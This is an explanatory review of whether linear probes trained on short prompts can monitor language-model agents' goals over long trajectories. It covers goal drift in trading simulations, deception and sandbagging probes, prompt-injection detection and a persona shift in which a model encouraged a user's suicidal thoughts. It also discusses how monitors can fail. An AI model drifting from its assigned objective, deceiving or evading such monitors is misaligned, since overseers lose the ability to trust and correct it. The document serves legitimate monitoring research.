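# Transfer of linear goal probes from short prompts to long agent trajectories

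## Goal probes and the question of transfer

A linear goal probe is a small classifier that estimates, from a language model's internal activations, which objective the model is pursuing. Researchers usually train these probes on short labelled prompts, but they would most like to use them to monitor agents, which are language models that call tools and work through a task in repeated steps of observing, reasoning and acting. Each step adds to the text the model works from, and a run of a few dozen steps can approach a hundred thousand tokens. The question of transfer is whether a probe trained on short prompts still gives usable estimates that far into a run.

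### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from those before it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the usual design. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention block gathers information from the token's own position and all earlier ones, a feedforward network processes the result, and both add their output to the vector:

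vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feedforward output

This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, and most probes read from it.

The trouble with long runs begins with attention, which mixes earlier context into each word's activation. In a two-sentence prompt, the activation for the word "buy" draws only on those two sentences. At step 60 of a trading run, the activation for the same word draws on some portion of sixty steps of prices, emails, tool results and the model's own earlier reasoning. If a probe was trained on two-sentence prompts, its training set contains no activation like this, even if the objective is the same in both places.

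### Building a probe

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) describes a probe as a supervised classifier that extracts information from a model's representations, and traces linear probes to Alain and Bengio. Researchers have since fitted probes for sentiment, factual knowledge, and location in space and time. A goal probe is the same kind of classifier, trained with goals as the labels.

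Suppose someone wants to tell whether a model that manages a portfolio is pursuing profit or low carbon emissions. The builder writes a few hundred pairs of short prompts. Within a pair everything matches (the stocks, the news, the wording of the request) except one sentence, which names the objective. The builder runs the model on every prompt, saves the activation at a chosen layer and a chosen token, often the last, and labels it 1 for profit or 0 for emissions. It remains to find a vector of weights w, as long as the activation, and a single number b, such that the score

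s = w·x + b

comes out high for activations x with label 1 and low for those with label 0. The product w·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so the score measures how far x lies along the direction w.

The simplest way to get w is to take the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, w = μ₁ − μ₀. Setting b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2 then puts a score of zero halfway between the class means. Logistic regression instead turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. It can use correlations among the entries of x that averaging ignores, but it may also fit chance patterns in the training prompts. With either method, the builder then picks a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm.

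The accuracy of a linear goal probe depends heavily on the layer it is applied to. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a 2025 paper, fitted linear probes to a six-layer transformer trained on sequences of behaviour in a grid world. Although nothing in the data explicitly identified the subgoals behind that behaviour, the probes could recover them from layers deep in the network. After more than 100,000 training steps, however, accuracy fell again close to the output.

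The results of a probe can also depend on which token's activations it reads, even within one step of one run. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, probed the open model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a maze written out as text. They took activations before and after the model reasoned about its next move. The earlier ones held broad spatial cues and longer plans, while the later ones were more specific to the immediate action. Arghal and colleagues also found that the model's rough map of the maze, including the goal's location, was encoded non-linearly in the activations, so a linear probe may miss it.

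*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains probes to separate a preferred answer from a rejected answer to the same prompt. It takes the residual stream at each answer's final token, one layer at a time, and subtracts one vector from the other. It then trains a logistic regression on the difference, labelled 1, and its negation, labelled 0. The subtraction is meant to stop the probe from relying on the absolute size of activations, and it also cancels any offset that the two answers share. But an agent in the middle of a task has no paired run with the opposite objective to subtract. The probe has to score x alone, so any offset in x affects the score.

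### Measuring a probe's errors

The table gives invented scores for eight cases. In four of them the model has stopped pursuing its assigned objective, so an alarm would be correct. The last column adds 2.5 to every score, as could happen if late activations all had the same extra component along w.

| Case | Left its objective? | Score | Score plus 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 2.1 | 4.6 |
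| B | yes | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| C | yes | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| D | yes | −0.2 | 2.3 |
| E | no | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| F | no | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| G | no | −1.1 | 1.4 |
| H | no | −1.8 | 0.7 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the original scores raise an alarm for A, B, C and E. The miss rate is the share of true cases that raise no alarm, here one in four (D). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, also one in four (E). Both rates depend on the threshold.

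AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The table has sixteen such pairs, and the positive case scores higher in all of them except D and E, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Random guessing would give 0.5.

In the last column, the cases are in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.94. But all eight scores now exceed the threshold of 0.5, so the false-positive rate is 100% and the alarm is useless. Moving the threshold to 3.0 restores the old error rates. This is recalibration, which changes the threshold or score scale but keeps the same w. A good AUROC on long runs therefore does not show whether the alarm that worked on short prompts would work there.

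### What "goal" can label

Papers on goal probes use the word "goal" for several different things, and a probe can be accurate for one and useless for another.

The instructed objective is the easiest goal to label because the prompt states it, but it can be far from what the system does. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (November 2026) shows this in a robot controller that takes camera images and written instructions. The study's goal read-outs raised an alarm in all 95 runs where the robot did something the instruction had forbidden, but also in all 25 runs where the instruction contained a prohibition and the robot stalled. The read-outs reflected the goal named in the instruction, and a rule that searched the instruction for the word "not" would have performed as well.

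A probe may also have learned the type of task. If every profit prompt in the training set is about oil companies and every emissions prompt is about solar panels, the probe can separate the classes without detecting an objective. In the robot study, for runs in which the instruction redirected the robot, a baseline that used only the task pair and the time elapsed reached an AUROC of 0.96 when all runs were pooled. Within a single pair, where that information helps less, the baseline fell to 0.76 and the activation probe scored 0.88. The confidence interval on the difference just includes zero, and a probe that used only the images and text did about as well as the activation probe.

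A third meaning of "goal" is preference. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one each model chose to do. From these choices it computed a utility for each task, which is higher the more readily the model picks that task. It then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the token that ends the user's turn, using 4,000 tasks for fitting, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. It also ran a baseline on the task text alone to check whether the tasks' content explained the result. A preference probe bears on what a model would choose if it had the choice, but an agent can be working faithfully on a task that scores low.

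For monitoring, the label of most interest is departure from the assigned task. It is also the hardest to learn from short prompts, because it describes a relation between two objectives, the one assigned and the one pursued. A model that buys oil stocks for profit is on task if its operator asked for profit and off task if the operator asked for low emissions. The purchase, and perhaps the activation along a "profit" direction, may be identical in the two cases. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), which concerns agents that act over hundreds or thousands of steps, distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the intention is absent from the later context. In binding drift, the intention and the things it refers to are present, but the link between them has failed. A probe for the presence of an objective could plausibly detect commitment drift, but it might miss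 binding drift because the objective is still present.

### Goal drift in long runs

Arghal and colleagues give two reasons why an agent's actions may not reveal its goal. Repeated failure may come from lack of ability and not from a different goal, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well when good behaviour serves that goal. Their maze experiment shows a mild case of this ambiguity. When they left a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. The moves alone cannot show whether the key was a goal or a distraction. Written reasoning has offered a second source of evidence, but it is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought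 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

The reason to look late in a run is goal drift, an agent's departure over time from the objective it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measures it in a stock-trading simulation. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm, and its system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of the context) sets a goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it holds. In each step, which represents one financial quarter, the agent sees news and growth forecasts, looks up emissions with a tool, and buys and sells stocks. The fast-growing stocks are the polluting ones, so the agent cannot serve both goals.

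Arike and colleagues then put the agent under pressure through the messages it received. News articles described rivals doing well under the opposite policy, stakeholders wrote angry emails, and coworkers sent distracting technical questions. Once the agent had begun to drift, further articles praised the new direction. None of these messages explicitly told the agent to change its goal. In a separate setting, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then switch to cutting emissions, and the agent had to notice for itself when to switch. Pursuing profit is correct before the switch and counts as drift after it, so a probe for profit cannot by itself detect departure from the assigned goal.

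The main drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run without pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into goal-aligned stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the share is higher under pressure, the score is zero. A second score measures inaction after a switch of goals, as the amount of the old, now misaligned portfolio that the agent has failed to sell, relative to the baseline. Each setting was run with 20 random seeds.

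All four models drifted in at least one condition. Under pressure and with a plain system prompt, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift considerably. After a switch of goals, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially once it had spent 16 steps on the temporary objective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for actions stayed at zero in all 240 of its switching runs, and it drifted only slightly through inaction in the hardest conditions. Across models, drift through inaction, in the form of failing to sell, was more common than drift through actions.

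A goal probe trained on hundred-token prompts would have to transfer to agent trajectories up to about a thousand times as long. Two steps of the temporary phase took about 2,900 tokens on average, sixteen took 18,400, and sixty-four took 90,800. At sixty-four steps, the count ranged from 69,600 for GPT-4o mini to 115,300 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The longest complete runs passed 140,000 tokens.

Length alone seems to have caused little of the drift, though. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, drift was much lower in nearly every comparison. When they kept the user messages but replaced the agent's replies with noise, drift rose with the number of noisy examples. They think the agents were copying patterns from their own context, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not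 statistically significant. Testing a probe on short prompts padded with filler therefore reproduces the length of a long run but leaves out what made the agents drift.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With profit as the goal and an explicit prompt, all of them showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

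Menon and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini play the first 30 steps, during which it drifted from its goal, and had each newer model take over for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Versions that reason at length before acting resisted better, though the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini often identified the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the trading experiments. In another test, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The results differed in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank insured patients first but was under pressure to rank by severity. Most models recovered after taking over from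 a drifting predecessor, and only Qwen3-235B kept notable drift.

Probe scores are hard to interpret in the inherited runs because the new model takes over a context full of text about the wrong objective, none of which it wrote. A high score at step 31 might come from that text or from the model adopting the objective. In some of these runs, the model names the correct goal but acts against it.

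### Four questions about transfer

"Does the probe transfer?" bundles together several ways of failing, with different symptoms and different repairs. It helps to take them apart.

1. Does the scale or mean of the activations shift? Suppose that late in a run every activation x becomes a·x + m, stretched by a factor a and moved by a constant vector m. The score becomes a(w·x) + w·m + b. The term w·m has nothing to do with the objective, but it raises or lowers every score alike. Some tokens are odd from the outset, notably attention sinks, which draw much of the attention whatever their content.
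2. Does pooling lose the signal? A probe gives one score per token and a long run has many thousands of tokens. Pooling turns them into a single number, for instance by taking the mean or the maximum, and a short burst of evidence may vanish in the one while a stray high score decides the other.
3. Does the threshold hold? The table above shows how an alarm can fail while the ranking of cases stays perfect. Even without any shift, hundreds of steps give a probe hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm.
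4. Does the direction still mean the same? If w tracked the model's objective in short prompts and tracks the topic of the recent text in long ones, no change of scale or threshold will help. The scores would be measuring something else.

The order of these checks matters in practice. A shifted mean or a bad threshold can be fixed with a small set of labelled examples from late in the trajectories, but a changed meaning requires either a new probe or the conclusion that a linear probe cannot do the job.

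Researchers hold three broad views about transfer. Some expect probes trained on short prompts to carry over, because the model represents an objective along much the same direction regardless of context length. Others expect directions to change meaning as context accumulates, so that a score at step 300 cannot be interpreted by the standards of the training set. A third group thinks the probe's training data should come from agent runs themselves. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) takes this approach with robot models, fitting linear probes on the activations and labels of every time step in a set of recorded trajectories.

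## The case that probes trained on short prompts carry over

The case for transfer starts with the fact that a language model applies the same weights to every token in its context. If a late layer computes the agent's actions partly from an objective represented in the residual stream, it uses the same weights at step 300 as at step 1, so earlier layers have to supply the objective in a form those weights can use. The simplest such form is one fixed direction. If the model uses one, a builder can find it with a few hundred pairs of short, clean prompts and apply it to the whole run, which takes far less work than collecting and labelling long runs.

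In symbols, suppose that an activation is

x = g·u + m + e

where g is +1 for one objective and −1 for the other, u is the direction in which the model writes the objective, m is the average contribution of everything else in the context, and e is variation from token to token. The probe's score is then

s = g(w·u) + w·m + w·e + b

Within a training pair only g differs, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels m and leaves 2u plus noise. This is why a difference of means can recover u from little data. Late in a run, the probe will still rank cases correctly as long as w·u stays large compared with the spread of w·e. For the old threshold to keep working, w·m must also stay roughly constant.

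The argument could fail in two ways. The model may not keep the objective in every token's activation, since attention can retrieve it from the system prompt whenever the model has to act. Or the probe may find a direction that correlates with the objective in short prompts but isn't the one the model uses in its computation.

### Scores that follow a changed preference

Preference probes offer the most direct support, because an experimenter can change what the model prefers and check whether the probe's score changes too. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research post about Gemma-3-27B, derives utilities from the model's choices between pairs of tasks, much like the study of persona-dependent preferences described earlier. It fits a linear probe to 10,000 single-task prompts and tests it on 2,000 new ones. The probe's scores correlate with the utilities at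 0.86. Given two tasks, the probe correctly predicts the model's choice 77% of the time.

Topic recognition could explain part of that result, since Gemma prefers maths tasks and avoids harmful requests, but a probe trained on eleven topics and tested on the twelfth still reached 0.82. A baseline that used only a separate small model's embedding of the task text reached 0.35 on held-out topics. The version of Gemma without instruction training reached 0.63, so much of what the probe detects seems to come from the later training that shapes how the model behaves as an assistant.

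The post then used system prompts to change the model's preferences on subjects the probe had never seen in training. For example, telling the model that it hated cheese changed both its choices and the probe's scores. On the targeted tasks, the two changes correlated at 0.95. The correlation was still 0.86 in a harder version, where the disliked subject appeared within a type of task the model likes, such as a maths problem about cheese. Utilities measured again under the simpler prompts correlated at only 0.11 with the original ones, yet the old probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.63. Another test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. Out of 50 tasks, the probe ranked the one matching that sentence first in 36 of 40 comparisons and second in the other four.

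Results were less consistent under role-play. The predictions of a probe trained on the default persona correlated with the preferences of a practical Midwesterner at 0.74 and an aesthete at 0.73, but with those of a villain at only 0.38. For a sadist, whose favourite tasks were the harmful requests, the correlation was −0.16. This last result is a concern for monitoring agents, because a monitor should detect a complete reversal of the model's usual preferences.

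A probe trained on the villain did predict the sadist's preferences, at 0.68, so the activations contained those preferences in linear form. When the training data covered four personas instead of one, with the total held at 2,000 tasks, the average correlation on other personas rose from 0.49 to 0.71. The failure therefore looks more like a gap in the training prompts than a limit of linear probes.

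There is some evidence that the model uses this direction. In the post, adding it to the activations of one task and subtracting it from those of the other shifted the model's choices by about 17% on pairs where it had been undecided. A random direction had no effect on average. With an effect of that size, other mechanisms could also be influencing the choice.

These experiments change the context a great deal but hardly lengthen it. Correlation, like AUROC, also ignores any constant added to all the scores.

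### Transfer to new kinds of text

Agent runs contain tool results, code and documents that look nothing like the prompts used to train a probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes work on unfamiliar text. They trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to detect whether an interaction could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and McKenzie and colleagues removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by telltale words such as "minor". They then tested the probes on six other collections, including medical records, chatbot conversations and tool-calling traces.

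The mean AUROC was above 0.91, about as good as that of medium-sized language models that read and judge the text, with roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model judge. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target collection improved the probe significantly. Synthetic text remained useful even with 256 such examples, so short synthetic prompts may be a good starting point even when they are not enough alone.

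The errors McKenzie and colleagues found by hand are also relevant to long runs. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery because it contained the word "emergency". Its score for a harmful request fell when they put the request after one for a Barcelona itinerary. If one harmless sentence can dilute the signal, sixty steps of routine tool results might dilute it much further.

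Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, give one of the few examples of a threshold carried over unchanged. They tested whether Llama-3.3-70B represents the difference between a test and real use. Their best general-purpose probe was trained on short pairs in which the same question about being under evaluation received opposite answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.816 on a separate benchmark, where prompt length alone gave 0.584. They set a threshold on that benchmark and applied it to four collections of deception tests, where the right answer was always "test". The probe's accuracy varied with the kind of text, at 100%, 94%, 81% and 37% on the four collections.

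### How much the training prompts must cover

If transfer depends on the training prompts, a builder needs to know how many kinds of prompt to write. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations and tested them on fourteen collections. The main experiments used Gemma-3-27B. The probes were meant to detect high-stakes situations, replies harmful to a person, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Instruction-following is the closest of these to a goal label because, like departure from an assigned task, it depends on how what the model did relates to what it was asked to do.

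Checkervarty fitted each learning curve with

A(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where A(n) is the AUROC after n training examples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it climbs. At n = m the probe has made half of its total gain, so m, the half-gain size, measures how much data it needs. The median was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following.

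Instruction-following needed the extra data because training on one kind of conversation helped less with other kinds than it did for the other two labels. It was no harder to learn within a single kind, since the half-gain size was between 7 and 11 synthetic examples for all three labels when training and test examples were of the same kind. Checkervarty measured transfer by training a probe on one kind and scoring it on the others, and called the resulting AUROC T. R is the number of mixed examples needed to replace one example of the same kind as the test examples. The table gives medians.

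| Label | Half-gain size | T, synthetic text | T, real text | R, real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 22 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Harmful reply | 22 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Follows the instruction | 164 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 4.7 |

The formula R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T), where K is the number of kinds, links the two. If a probe trained on one kind works perfectly on the others, T is 1 and R is 1, so any example is as good as any other. If it does no better than chance on the others, T is 0.5 and R equals K, so every kind needs its own data. With the real-text medians, and K of six for instruction-following and four for the other labels, the formula gives 1.8, 2.5 and 5.1, close to the measured values. A builder can therefore estimate the need for coverage before seeing real traffic, by writing several kinds of synthetic prompt and testing how well a probe trained on one kind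 works on the others.

Two of the six instruction-following collections test a small version of goal drift. In one, the user supplies a new document, but the wrong reply keeps the answer from the previous turn. In the other, the wrong second reply paraphrases the first. Probes trained on 80 synthetic examples scored only 0.65 and 0.61 on these collections. With 590 examples they scored 0.83 and 0.78, the lowest and third-lowest scores among the six. For these results, the model writing the training prompts was given a description of the test conversations. When it was given only the definition of the label, the average instruction-following score was 0.71, even with 590 examples.

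The high-stakes probes did worst on tool-calling traces, the closest thing in the study to agent runs. They scored 0.82 there and at least 0.96 on the other three collections. Probes trained on the test collections themselves averaged 0.98 across the four. Since no score can exceed 1, they must have scored at least 0.92 on the tool-calling traces. Training on synthetic prompts therefore missed some of the information that a linear probe could have used.

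This result supports the optimistic view that short prompts can work, provided they cover the kinds of situation an agent will meet, but goal-like labels seem to need the most coverage. Checkervarty notes that Kramár and colleagues, who built misuse probes for Google's Gemini, also found that broad generalization requires diverse training data. The experiment behind this result could not show whether long contexts also need their own training examples, because it cut every conversation at 1,024 tokens, while sixty-four steps of the trading simulation averaged nearly ninety times that.

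### Deception probes and the charge of selective success

High-stakes situations may be an easy target for probes because the text itself reveals them. Deception is a fairer comparison for goals, since the same sentence can be honest or deceptive depending on the model's intent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the usual deception probe in 2025. They trained it on short factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive. It scored above 0.96 on conversations about insider trading and on cases where a model deliberately underperformed on a test.

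*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the recipe more broadly on Gemma 2 9B, using ten collections of honest and deceptive replies. Some came from Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues' benchmark of six deception scenarios. The standard probe averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a Liars' Bench game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. On MASK, in which the model is pressured to deny facts it would otherwise state correctly, the probe scored 0.374, so honest replies tended to rank above lies.

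In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks about software problems on the 737 MAX. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe responds more to whether an answer clashes with the role than to whether it is false, since a loyal spokesperson would lie here. A goal probe would make a similar error if it flagged an agent that refused a bad instruction in the middle of a task and returned to its assigned goal.

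The training text may also contribute. It is off-policy, meaning that the builder feeds the factual statements to the model as if the model had written them. According to Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues found in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* that how the training data is generated matters most when a behaviour is defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form. An objective is also a matter of intent, so a goal probe trained on ready-made replies could be more exposed to this problem than a high-stakes probe.

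Defenders of short-prompt probes can argue that a failed transfer shows only that one training set produced the wrong direction. Natarajan and colleagues, who trained 2,000 probes, offer some support. They found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. With an instruction about lying under pressure, the score on MASK rose from 0.374 to 0.697. The best-matched instruction averaged 0.797 over all ten collections, but they picked it using the test results, which a monitor in use could not do. The best single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721, only slightly above the standard one.

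Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) provide stronger support in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five types, such as definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional stories. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, but these probes largely failed (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model lied to agree with a user or when the user had asked for false statements. A single linear probe trained on all five types and both forms of lying performed well on every one, so a general direction existed that training on narrower data had not found.

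Ying and colleagues could also predict which transfers would fail. The obvious measure of similarity between two probes is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, but it counts every dimension equally, including many along which the activations hardly vary. They weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

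For example, the two-dimensional probes w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the activations have variance 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, the similarity weighted by variance is 99.91/100.09, or 0.998, and the two probes rank cases almost identically. Across pairs of training and test sets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

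On long runs, two probes that look different may work equally well. But a probe can also lose accuracy without any change in w or the model's objective, simply because late activations vary along other dimensions. The measure could help diagnose such a failure, but it needs a second probe trained on late activations, so the builder still has to label long runs.

The same experiments weaken the argument from shared weights. Ying and colleagues found that adding directions specific to one type of truth to the model's activations raised its confidence in correct answers, while adding the general direction slightly lowered it. If the model relied on the general direction, adding it should have made the model more truthful. The general direction may instead be a by-product that the model does not compute with, in which case there would be no reason to expect it to stay fixed as the context grows.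 The defenders' successful probe had also been trained on examples of every type of lie in the test, so applying their remedy to agents would mean training on agent runs.

### A reference point inside the same context

Another way to make a probe carry over is to score the change in the activation, so that the surrounding context matters less. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used this method against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page the model reads. They call it task drift when the model departs from the user's task because of text it should have treated only as data. Task drift is narrower and more sudden than goal drift.

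The method records the last token's activation twice, once after the model has processed only the user's task (x₀) and once after it has also processed the document (x₁). A logistic regression then uses the difference x₁ − x₀, called the activation delta, to separate clean documents from documents with an injected task. In most experiments, a template around the input also included an instruction to list the requests the model was about to carry out, which concentrates information about the task at the last token. The method worked without the template on the one model tested that way.

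Subtraction removes anything that affects both readings equally, such as the topic or the phrasing of the user's request. In a long trajectory, it could also remove slow shifts if the first reading came just before each new tool result. Suppose irrelevant context adds 0.05 to the score at every step. By step 60 it has raised the score by 3.0, but it adds only 0.05 to the difference between steps 59 and 60. An injected instruction that adds 2.0 at step 60 would stand out.

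Gradual goal drift would not stand out in step-to-step deltas. If the agent's objective moves by 2.0 over forty steps, each delta contains 0.05 of that drift, no more than the harmless shift. Measuring from step 1 would preserve the drift but also include the accumulated harmless shift. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to conversations turn by turn, but they tested it on single inputs.

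The training set held 418,110 clean examples and the same number with injections, built mostly from questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs. The test set added code requests, malicious instructions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), none of which appeared in training. The probe on the best layer reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 for each of six models. To check that the probe did more than detect questions in a document, Abdelnabi and colleagues compared injected questions with the same questions worked naturally into the text. A probe on a middle-to-late layer of Phi-3 3.8B separated the two with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.577 for an early layer.

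Some test examples had several paragraphs, which helped rule out length as a clue. The longest inputs were in a private set of about 13,000 examples, which included documents of more than 10,000 tokens along with other languages, unusual encodings and tool use. The probe scored 0.934 on this set without retraining and 0.989 with it. Each score covers all these changes together, so the effect of length alone is unknown. Even so, it is encouraging that a probe trained on paragraphs lost so little on such a mixture.

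A delta may nonetheless reflect what the model has read rather than what it is trying to do. Using a second, non-linear detector, Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar values whether or not the model carried out the injected task. A security filter should raise an alarm in both cases, but a goal monitor has to distinguish them. Abdelnabi and colleagues also leave open whether the deltas reflect the meaning of the task or only structural signs of a misplaced instruction. Later work on injections has moved to agents, and *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains its probes on agent traces from the start.

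### Evidence by depth

The decisive experiment would be to train a goal probe on short prompts and measure its accuracy at increasing depths in long agent runs. A search of preprints found no study that does this.

The nearest evidence is about persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates a model's usual assistant character from other characters. They told three open models to play 275 roles, such as a jester or an oracle, and asked the same 240 questions in each. They subtracted the average activation over the roles from the average for the default assistant. Like a simple goal probe, the resulting direction is a difference of means from short exchanges.

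Lu and colleagues followed this direction turn by turn through longer conversations. In one, Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Its activations moved steadily away from the assistant end, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range along the direction mitigated this, which is good evidence that a direction found in short exchanges still affected behaviour many turns later. Conversations about coding and other bounded tasks stayed near the assistant end, which suggests that conversation length alone doesn't push activations along the direction.

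The result is only indirect evidence about goal probes, because an agent can keep its helpful character while pursuing the wrong objective, as when a trading agent politely buys oil stocks for a low-emissions fund. Coding conversations stayed close to the default persona, which suggests that measuring this direction would reveal little in ordinary agent work. The study's conversations were also chats, without the long tool results that fill an agent's context.

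The maze experiments of Arghal and colleagues did use an agent, but they measured how accurately probes could predict its next several moves from one activation, and how that accuracy changed with the number of moves ahead. The best probe, a two-layer network, predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activations taken after the model had reasoned. These results show how far ahead a plan can be read at a given moment, but they leave open whether a probe trained early in a run would still work near its end.

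## The case that a direction changes meaning as context accumulates

The case for transfer assumes that x = g·u + m + e, where context changes m and e but not u, the direction in which the model writes its objective. Those who doubt transfer think that u changes too. A probe could then fail even after every late activation had been corrected to the mean and scale of the training set. Suppose the correction removes m entirely, so that the score is g(w·u) plus noise. If w·u is 2 in short prompts, cases with g = +1 score around 2 and cases with g = −1 score around −2. If w·u has become −2 by step 300, the two groups have swapped places, and an AUROC of 0.94 has become 0.06. Recalibration cannot fix this, because at any threshold the probe flags a larger share of harmless cases than of true ones. Multiplying w by −1 would work only if we knew in which runs, and on which subjects, the sign had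 reversed.

Most of the evidence comes from probes for truth, which researchers have studied far more than probes for goals. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applied three probing methods to four models and found that irrelevant text still had a sizeable effect on a sentence's position along the truth direction. This shift can leave true sentences above false ones, but Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found cases where that order reversed, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

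### Measuring a reversal

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true, which stopped a probe from scoring well by favouring "yes". They removed ambiguous questions by hand. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others concerned the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

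The researchers put each question into the context twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the residual stream at the answer token. Supplying both answers let them see how the model represented the false answer as well as the true one. They fitted a logistic regression to predict whether an answer was factual, using 90% of the generic questions and holding out the rest. They chose the layer where this probe worked best on held-out generic questions, including ones asked after the long conversations. This favours the probe, since someone who trains only on short prompts has no data from long conversations for choosing a layer.

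Lampinen and colleagues summarise the probe's performance with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The sum is over the questions q, where a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the non-factual answer, and φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability. The table shows an invented example with three questions. Each cell shows the factual answer's score minus the non-factual answer's score.

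| Question | Turn 0 | Turn 3 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 − (−2.0) = 5.0 | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 | −1.5 − 1.0 = −2.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0 | 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 | 0.5 − 0.0 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.0 | 0.0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −1.0 − 1.5 = −2.5 |
| Margin | 10.0 | 2.0 | −4.5 |

Adding a constant to every score leaves the margin unchanged, and multiplying every score by a positive number cannot change the margin's sign, so neither can explain the change from 10.0 to −4.5. At turn 6, any threshold accepts at least as many false answers as true ones. The margin can also hide differences between questions, since the true answer to the second question still scores higher than the false one.

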